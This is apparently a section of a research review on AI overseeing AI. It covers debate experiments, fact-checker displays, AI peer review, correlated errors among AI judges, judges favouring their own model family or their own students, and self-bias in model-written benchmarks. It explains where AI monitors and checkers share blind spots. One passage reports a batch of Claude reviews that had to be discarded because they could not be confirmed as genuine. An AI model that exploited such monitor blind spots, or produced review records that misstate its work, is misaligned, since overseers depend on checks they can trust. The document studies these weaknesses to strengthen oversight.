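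Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in five experiments with a total of 507 people. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. When the model argued for a single answer, people's accuracy barely changed, going from 51% to 49%. When two copies of the model argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19, with accuracy up 6.9% after a debate and down 1.3% after advice from one model.

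In both studies, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so people could gain nothing by deferring to it. An adviser that chose its own side and was usually right would have looked better. Still, debate offers a way to correct omissions that a single critique does not, because each side has a reason to bring up what the other leaves out. It is less clear how well this works, since 58% accuracy on two-choice questions is not much better than guessing, and two copies of one model may both overlook the same point.

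### Showing evidence or showing conclusions

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's work people should see. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim, and gives a label and a confidence level. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individuals working alone were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time.

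A developer would most want a person's judgement on those 280 sentences. Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people, and showed each group a different part of the AI's output or none of it. Individual accuracy on these sentences was 69.3% with no help and 73.3% with search results and selected quotations, the only form of help that produced a significant improvement overall. The table compares some of the groups when the AI's own label was right and when it was wrong, though not every group saw that label.

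| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct (no significant change) |
| Label and confidence | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and label | 86% correct | Significantly worse |
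| Quotations, reasoning, label and confidence | 84% correct | Significantly worse |
| Two opposing fact-checks | No significant change | No significant change |

Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as trusting the AI so much that people do worse than they would alone when it is wrong. The full display produced the largest gains when the AI was right, but people lost those gains by following it when it was wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2023) had already found that people relied too much on ChatGPT's explanations in fact-checking.

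Unlike a label, which gives only a verdict, a quotation with a web address lets people open the page and read it. The AI still chose the quotations, so it could have left out the ones that mattered. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may often have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, which would explain why they did no measurable harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for people shown a model's two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong.

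The opposing fact-checks, a short form of debate, neither helped nor hurt. People may have ignored them because they had twice as much text as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue both sides. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence against debate in general.

Jain and colleagues also tried dividing the work. They used the AI's label when it was confident and a majority vote of people otherwise. This was right for 89.3% of all sentences, or 91.3% if the people saw search results and quotations. Some of the extra two points may be due to practice, because the group that saw them included raters from earlier rounds.

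Practice mattered by a third round of experiments, when the average accuracy of unassisted raters on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped raters with the difficult sentences, and the full display made them significantly less accurate. A developer who had tested the display only on beginners would have missed this.

### Reviews of scientific papers

Peer reviewers of a journal or conference paper list its flaws, which an editor can check, but they usually also give it a score, which is a verdict. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial with one paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected in 2025. The four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique with no score. Four new people read the critique and gave the paper 5, 5,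 5 and 6, though only two of them had opened it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have drawn all four readers towards the borderline between acceptance and rejection. If so, their scores are not independent.

A trial with four readers and one paper provides very little evidence. Wang and colleagues chose the paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much, so a second group of four would probably have agreed more closely even without a critique. Nobody scored the paper under the same conditions without the critique, and the original scores date from after the paper's authors had replied to their reviewers. The trial shows how a critique might influence its readers, but measuring the effect would require a much larger trial.

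There is much more evidence that AI reviews can be useful. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. They collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and the more senior researchers who oversee the reviewers. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

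Among reviewers and senior researchers, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. These are the opinions of people who chose to answer. Biswas and colleagues also tested their system by planting 783 errors in published papers. According to an AI judge, the system's reviews identified 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for reviews that a model wrote from a single prompt.

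The reviews missed about a third of the planted errors, including some that the system had found. The system examines a paper in stages and then combines the findings into one review. The stage that looked for problems with a paper's significance caught 53% of the planted errors of that type, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%. Checking every criticism in a finished review would not have revealed the errors that the system found and left out.

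In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. But 92.3% of the points from those human reviewers were correct, and the AI reviewers' rates were 6 to 10 percentage points lower. The AI reviews may still be worthwhile for an editor who has time to check each point and discard the false ones, but an editor who doesn't check will carry the extra errors into the decision.

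AI scores seem less useful than AI criticisms. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared average human and AI scores for 8,015 papers. The human scores would rank an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, and the AI scores would do so 71% of the time. The comparison favours the human scores, because conferences use them to decide which papers to accept. More seriously, a model could raise a paper's AI score by rewording the paper without improving the science.

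AAAI labelled its AI reviews, so readers could allow for weaknesses like these. Readers have no such warning when a reviewer uses AI without permission and submits the result as their own.

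## AI models that check related models

Human review is slow and expensive, so developers often have a model check answers with no person involved. The checker may be the model that wrote the answers, a related model from the same company, or a competitor's model trained on much of the same text. A checker that resembles the model that wrote the answers may approve more of the wrong ones, which would make its approval less reliable.

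Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and two checkers, one related to the model and one unrelated, each approve 95% of its right answers. The unrelated checker approves 20% of wrong answers, so an answer it approves is 95% likely to be right. The related checker shares some of the model's mistakes and approves 60% of wrong answers, so its approval raises the probability only to 86%.

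In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this improvement the verifier gain. The gain here is 15 points for the unrelated checker and 6 for the related one. They studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems with known answers. Models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker in another family (a family is a developer's line of related models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3). Models that were better at solving problems more readily approved wrong answers from themselves or their family. Checkers also let through more wrong answers when their own solutions were more like those of the model they were checking.

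Bias may be only one reason why strong models gain so little from checking themselves. Another may be that a separate check mostly repeats one the model has already done, since phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models'.

### What a panel of judges is worth

A developer who doubts one AI judge can ask several and take a majority vote. This works well if the judges err independently. To see how much is lost when they don't, score each judge 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each judge's errors have variance v, the average of n judges has variance

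(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m independent judges would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten judges with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent judges. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here.

If two judges are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they are both wrong on 13.6% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. When the first judge is wrong, the second is also wrong 68% of the time.

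*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but nine independent models would, on average, all have been wrong on fewer than one. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas those of nine independent models would almost always have been right.

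The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. On two similar sets of problems, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Models may make the same errors because some questions are harder for everyone, but Kohli found that this explained little of the shortfall. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with most people, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

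*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models from three different companies. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. In a wider comparison, errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

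Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models (0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right less often (91.5%) than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). The formula measures only how much the judges' errors overlap, not how many errors each judge makes, so a developer can't choose a panel by effective number alone.

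Overlap among the judges can also mislead someone comparing two systems. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, vote on batches of 100 questions. One system looked significantly better in 79% of the batches when they treated all 1,000 votes in a batch as separate observations, but in only 52% when they treated each question as one observation.

Models can be especially likely to give the same wrong answers in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

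Agreement between models still carries some information. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared two ways to select among a model's candidate answers. On all seven sets of problems tested, choosing the answer that other models agreed on worked better than letting the model that wrote the answers choose.

### How alike two models are

The correlation of errors counts two models as alike whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. It also ignores how confident they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure for multiple-choice questions that avoids both problems:

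similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models would reach through their accuracy alone. If their accuracies are a and b and each question has k options, it is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers those where both happen to pick the same wrong option.

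With four options, two models that are each 90% accurate should agree on 81.3% of questions. If they agree on 85%, their similarity is 0.20. Two models that are each 50% accurate should agree on 33.3%, so if they agree on 50%, their similarity is 0.25. The second pair is more alike even though it agrees much less often. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options instead of its single choice, so two models that split their probability between the same two answers do not count as opposites.

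Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but after adjusting for accuracy the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

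A judge model can favor related models even if it has no preference for familiar prose. Without an answer key, it compares each answer with the one it would have given, so it approves mistakes it would have made too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially related ones. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when it would have answered incorrectly. A developer who uses last year's model to grade this year's may underestimate the new one.

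Kim and colleagues compared over 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. But one of the closest matches was between a Google model, text-unicorn, and Palmyra X V3 from the company Writer, which gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Comparing errors can therefore show that models may have an undisclosed shared origin.

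Both studies found that errors become more alike as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty did not seem to be the main reason. Hossain and colleagues' results for newer models fit the trend, but the researchers could not identify the cause. When they trained three small judges by reinforcement learning, the correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly.

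Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the trend. Suppose two judges choose between two answers, and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, both judges will usually be marked wrong on those questions, and their measured errors will correlate at 0.33. As judges become more accurate, a larger share of their apparent errors comes from the key. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed their result, but they report that test for the ten weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

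Differences between models are useful in training too. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had been less similar before this training, presumably because the smaller one had learned things that the larger one had not.

### The same conversation, a fresh one or another model

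Marking multiple-choice answers is a narrow kind of checking. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, then planted five errors in each piece, 150 in total. Claude reviewed the work either in the conversation where it had written it or in a fresh conversation where it saw only the finished piece. Three models from other companies also reviewed the work, with or without the original request. Each kind of reviewer went through all 30 pieces three times.

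A program compared the reviewers' findings with the list of planted errors. In the table, F1 combines the two percentages before it and is high only if both are high.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same conversation, second pass | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
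| GPT-5.4, work only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4, work and request | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work and request | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work and request | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |

A fresh conversation made little difference to Claude's score, and GPT-5.4's lead over Claude could be chance. Of the reviewers in the table, only Claude on its second pass scored significantly differently from Claude in a fresh conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

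The reviewers differed more in which errors they found. In the first round, Claude in a fresh conversation found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4, also without the request, found 64. Together they found 85 errors (56.7% of the total), and both reviewers found 35 of those 85 (41%). Two fresh reviews by Claude found significantly fewer between them, 64 (42.7%).

Across all the rounds, two reviews by the same model in the same setting shared 52% to 62% of the errors that either found. Claude's fresh reviews shared 46% with GPT-5.4's and 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash's. They shared 60% with Claude's reviews in the original conversation, so starting fresh did not seem to change what Claude noticed.

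Claude and GPT-5.4 were still not independent reviewers. One found 56 errors and the other found 64. If they had been independent, they would have had about 24 of those errors in common and found about 96 in total. In the experiment they had 35 in common, so together they found 85 and missed 65.

The best reviewer also depended on the material. On code, Claude in a fresh conversation had the highest F1 (40.7%, against 37.2% for the best outside reviewer). On the tutorials, every outside model beat Claude in every setting, with GPT-5.4 scoring 42.1% against 24.5% for Claude in a fresh conversation. Song did not test these differences for significance. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, most often when they flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent.

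The experiment can't show whether GPT-5.4 helped because it was different or because it was good at finding errors. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, and one review from each model found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude also planted the errors on purpose, so they may be unlike the mistakes a model makes because it lacks the relevant knowledge, which a related model would be most likely to miss.

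The matching program is another weakness. It relied partly on Korean keywords, but Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh reviews in the first round in English, so the program may have given Claude too little credit. Song also had to discard one round of Claude's reviews in the original conversation because 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and nobody could confirm that the reviews were real. These records looked like all the others, and Song discovered the problem only by auditing how they were produced.

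### Judges that mark their own students

A model may have helped to shape another model that it is judging for the first time. Many developers judge a student model with the teacher that generated its training data, or with a model related to that teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) give that name to the resulting bias, in which a judge favours students trained on data from itself or a related model.

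In the preference leakage study, researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three teacher models judge contests between these students. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student in 60% of contests against Gemini's student, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in 40%. That student's average win rate across the two judges is 50%, and the rate GPT-4o gives it is 20% higher than that average. The preference leakage score is the average of this excess and the corresponding one for Gemini and its student.

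Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that generated the training data. These scores are averages over two sets of questions for Mistral-7B students, with GPT and Gemini models as teachers and judges.

| Who generated the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
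| A model trained on the judge's answers, using new prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series (for example, GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family (for example, GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge) | 2.8% |

The bias was almost as strong across an extra generation but much weaker between siblings. The lowest figure may be partly due to the older judges, which could have been less consistent in general.

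The score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero (−0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students). It measures only how far two judges differ, so this might mean either that neither judge was biased or that both favoured the same style.

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained for the task named the right teacher 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The traces seem to lie largely in style and layout. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style roughly halved the bias score for GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. On a separate set of answers that people had judged, paraphrasing did not reduce the bias, but adjusting the judge's scores using held-out examples cut it from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

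The score rose with the share of the training data that came from the teacher, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared. Most developers do not publish what they trained on, so someone choosing a judge often can't tell whether it generated training data for the model it is grading.

### How much family preference matters

Judges also seem to favour their own family even when nobody has deliberately trained one model on another. This is hard to measure because the family's answers may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much differences in quality can distort the measurement. Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families tested and Yi's the weakest, so comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others makes Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi look neutral.

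Awuni and colleagues took one model family's answers at a time and tested whether the judge from that family supported them more than the other judges did. All four judges favored their own family's answers, by margins ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The preference did not shrink when the researchers accounted for which answers people preferred.

Familiar wording seems to account for much of judges' preference for text from their own model family. On average, judges gave each word or word fragment in that text about twice the probability they gave to other text. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. If predictable wording attracts a judge, the judge may also favour an unrelated model that writes in the same way. The order of the answers was a larger problem, since reversing it changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

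Other studies find that judges show little preference for their own model family, or are harsher on it. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than the other judges were. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for a judge's own family.

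*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find faulty steps in reasoning about sound recordings. Six models reviewed both their own reasoning and other models'. Two of them, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, did better on their own, perhaps because its style was familiar. The other four did worse on their own, and the gap was largest for the two strongest of the four.

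A measurable preference may also be too small to change a result. In *CSWBench*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge Chinese stories in which characters or narrators switch into English. Twelve models wrote the stories, and three people rated a sample. Relative to the human ratings, the GPT judge favored short stories by GPT models over those by other families by about half a point out of 20. It showed no clear preference for its own work among longer stories. Dropping the GPT judge's scores for all GPT models did not change the ranking of the twelve models.

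The models' average scores for short stories, taken over two judges, ranged from 13.6 to 15.5, so a half-point bias in one judge moved a model's average by only about a quarter of a point. The same bias could decide the winner in a closer contest. GPT-5.6-Sol also helped write the story prompts, and dropping its scores does not undo any advantage this gave its family. In a small separate test, changing the prompt writer left the rankings broadly the same.

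### When a related checker is still worth having

A related checker's objections can be stronger evidence than its approval. The related checker in the first example rejects 5% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Its rejection therefore raises the probability that an answer is wrong from 20% to 67%, while its approval is only weak evidence that an answer is right. If someone can confirm a flaw, it counts regardless of who pointed it out.

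The type of task matters too. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with logic puzzles, Sudoku and mathematics, where a solution can be hard to find but easy to test. It helped less with factual questions, because the checker needs nearly the same knowledge as the model that answered. A model that learned the wrong date for a treaty will not correct a related model that learned it from the same text, but it may well notice that a Sudoku row contains two sevens.

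A capable model from the same family can also be a more useful checker than a weak model from another family, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's results in Song's experiment suggest. When both are capable, the model from another family is usually the better checker. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a Qwen model answered 66.5% of factual questions correctly when the prompt contained a misleading appeal to authority, and 74.0% when a model from the same family checked its answers. GPT-4o was the better checker for three of the four kinds of misleading prompt in the study.

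Knowing which company made a checking model is only a rough guide to whether it will catch another model's errors. Models from different companies can share most of their errors, and models from the same company sometimes grade each other strictly. A developer can measure how often the checker approves wrong answers from the model it will be checking. Fifty answers known to be wrong are enough to tell a 20% approval rate from a 60% one, because chance typically shifts the result by only six or seven points. Once the developer has that measurement, knowing that the two models are related adds little for the kind of questions tested.

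But people can only build such a set from questions they can already answer. When the work is too hard for anyone to mark, a developer has to guess whether the measured rate still holds, and the two models' training data is one of the few clues available.

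## Test questions written by AI or selected with it

New tests become too easy for leading models within months, and having people write replacements is slow and expensive. Developers therefore have models write test questions and often score the answers too. For languages with few trained translators, there may be no affordable alternative. The risk is self-bias, a model's tendency to do better when it writes the test or scores the answers than its results with other models' tests and scoring would justify.

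### Three tests with three winners

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich measured self-bias in translation. They chose three of the best translation models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per language pair, following instructions that varied the topic, length and style. All three translated every text, and the model that had written the text scored all three translations from 1 to 6. The researchers turned the scores into ranks, with 1 the best. The table gives the average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. The averages are low because translations with equal scores share the better rank.

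| Who wrote and scored the test | Rank of Gemini's translations | Rank of GPT's translations | Rank of Claude's translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.525 | 1.564 |
| GPT | 1.509 | 1.222 | 1.782 |
| Claude | 1.457 | 1.506 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on both of the others. Xu and colleagues define a model's score for self-bias as

rank the model gives itself − mean rank the other models give it.

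For Claude, this is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550. A negative score means the model ranks itself better than the others rank it.

To separate the effect of writing the texts from the effect of scoring the translations, the researchers replaced the models' scores with those of MetricX-QE, Google's program for rating translations. They also had the models score translations of texts written by people.

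| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote the texts and scored the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Scored translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

All three models were significantly more biased when they scored translations of their own texts than when they only wrote the texts. This fits the evidence that AI judges favour their own work and the work of related models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing the texts and the bias from scoring the translations compound. The table only partly supports this, because Gemini and GPT were more biased when they scored translations of other people's texts than when they also wrote the texts. The human-written texts differed from the models' in other ways, so the last row is not directly comparable with the rest.

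### Why a model does well on its own texts

One cause of self-bias is that models avoid texts they translate badly. In the main experiment, each model wrote an English translation along with each text. When Xu and colleagues asked for the text alone, the average error score for Gemini's Bemba texts rose from 2.73 to 8.49, so Gemini had apparently been choosing sentences it could translate. Claude's score barely changed, from 3.89 to 4.07. Self-bias persisted without the translations, at −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT and −0.763 for Claude in Bemba, so avoidance cannot fully explain it.

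The other cause is that models repeat their own patterns. The researchers compared texts by the sequences of characters they shared. In Bemba and Aymara, a model's texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled the other models' texts. In an extreme case, Gemini wrote a passage in Aymara about mobile phones that repeated the word "lurawinak" dozens of times. Gemini's own translation replaced the repetition with "various other activities". Heavy repetition of this kind appeared in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's.

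The repetition gave Gemini only a small advantage. Gemini cleanly translated 12 of its own 89 repetitive texts, while GPT cleanly translated 8 of them and Claude 5. Claude wrote no repetitive texts but had the largest self-bias, so most of the effect must come from subtler patterns or something else.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether more varied texts would reduce the bias. From each model's 200 texts, they took the 50 most similar to the model's other texts and the 50 least similar. With MetricX-QE as the scorer, self-bias went from −0.240 on the most similar texts to −0.170 on the least similar for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and from −0.205 to 0.045 for Claude. Variety helped less when the models also scored the translations. Claude's self-bias was still −0.600 on its least similar texts, and GPT's hardly changed.

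### How far the result reaches

The bias was strongest in languages that the models write poorly. When they wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias scores were between −0.15 and 0.14. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions for chatbots. In English and Korean, the bias was near zero for Gemini and Claude, but about −0.21 for GPT, almost the same as in Bemba (−0.218). Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the bias in both languages as near zero. For translation between major languages, the bias is hard to measure. From Chinese into English, every model's average score was above 5.5 out of 6, which left little room for favouritism to show.

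The formula also uses the other models' rankings as a stand-in for the truth. Suppose all three models translate a text equally well. Gemini and GPT give every translation rank 1, but Claude gives itself rank 1 and the others rank 2. Claude's self-bias is then 1 − 1 = 0, while Gemini's and GPT's are each 1 − (1 + 2)/2 = −0.5. Claude's bias shows up in the scores of the two unbiased judges, so the scores are a poor guide to which model is the most biased.

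Each model came first on its own test regardless of the formula. Some of those wins may reflect a real difference, since a model may be better than the others at translating its own texts. The test would then compare the models accurately on those 200 texts but be misleading about how well they translate Bemba in general.

A model can still write a useful test for models much weaker than itself. Of three open models, Gemini, GPT and Claude all ranked Gemma first, Mistral second and Qwen third.

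### Tests with an answer key

Translations have no single right answer, so someone has to judge them. A multiple-choice test needs no judge, provided its answer key is right. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write such tests and compared the results with those from established tests written by people. Because some tests are harder than others, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group. If a model scores 66% on the human test and 72% on its own, and the group averages 60% on both, its ratios are 1.10 and 1.20. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10. In the study, self-bias averaged 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding.

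The researchers then changed one part of the test at a time. In mathematics, a model's ratio rose by 0.021 when the model reworded the human questions, which measures the effect of familiar style. The ratio rose by 0.025 when the model chose the questions but another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reworded and answered them. It rose by 0.092 when the model only wrote the answer key for human questions.

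A model that writes an answer key benefits from the key's errors because it tends to make the same mistakes when it takes the test. Suppose a model writes the key for 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If it later gives the same answers, it scores 100%. A better model that answers 90% of the questions correctly, with errors independent of those in the key, matches the key on about 72 of the 80 questions where the key is right. It also answers about 18 of the other 20 correctly but is marked wrong on them, so it scores at most about 74%.

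Style mattered much less in these tests than one might expect from the translation study. But the tests were in English, where Xu and colleagues found few patterns specific to one model.

Some models, including DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, seemed to be at a disadvantage on model-written tests. Yuan and colleagues traced this to the human-written tests. Such tests don't compare models fairly if some models were trained on them, and a statistical check suggested that the training data of DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B included the human-written mathematics test or something close to it. This made their scores on that test too high, so they looked worse by comparison on new questions. The check also flagged both models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the human-written language test.

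Yuan and colleagues reduced self-bias by combining questions from several models. The models shared topics, reworded one another's questions and used one another's answers to correct the answer keys. The final test gave more weight to questions from models whose tests agreed with the overall results. Across all the settings, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with the human tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

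Most of the reduction in self-bias came from combining the tests, because each model then wrote only a fraction of the questions it was tested on. In mathematics, the rewording, shared topics and corrected keys together lowered self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100, and combining the tests then lowered it to 0.022. Combining tests doesn't remove mistakes that the models share. By o3-mini's count, the corrections raised the share of right answers in the keys from 87.7% to 89.2%. A test can therefore show little bias towards the models that wrote it and still have a key that is wrong on about one question in nine.

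### Keeping the questions that a model missed

Selection can bias a test even if people wrote all the questions and the answer key is correct. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. A developer who wants a harder test keeps only the 200 questions that the first model missed. On the recorded answers, the first model scores 0% and the second about 80%. The models are equally good, but the new test favours the second, and nobody could tell that by reading the questions.

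Running the first model again may correct only part of this. If it can never answer 100 of the 200 questions and gets the other 100 right half the time, it would answer about 50 correctly on a second run and score about 25%. The second model's 80% depends on its errors being independent of the first's. If it had missed half of the same 200 questions, it would score 50%. To interpret either score, a reader needs to know which model's mistakes determined the selection and how similar the tested model is to that model.

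### A test built from mistakes

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that openly uses this kind of selection. It collects questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions are in 136 groups, each with an original and three variations. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every question in a group correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row.

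The researchers tried each original question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This filter is much weaker than keeping only the questions that one model missed. Even if every model had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try, the question would have a 46% chance of being kept. So the models that helped select the questions still score far above zero. GPT-5.5 gets 84.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.0%.

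Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the questions to expose weaknesses and that the questions are not a uniform sample of everyday requests. But they point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions, and that models did about equally well on the originals and the variations.

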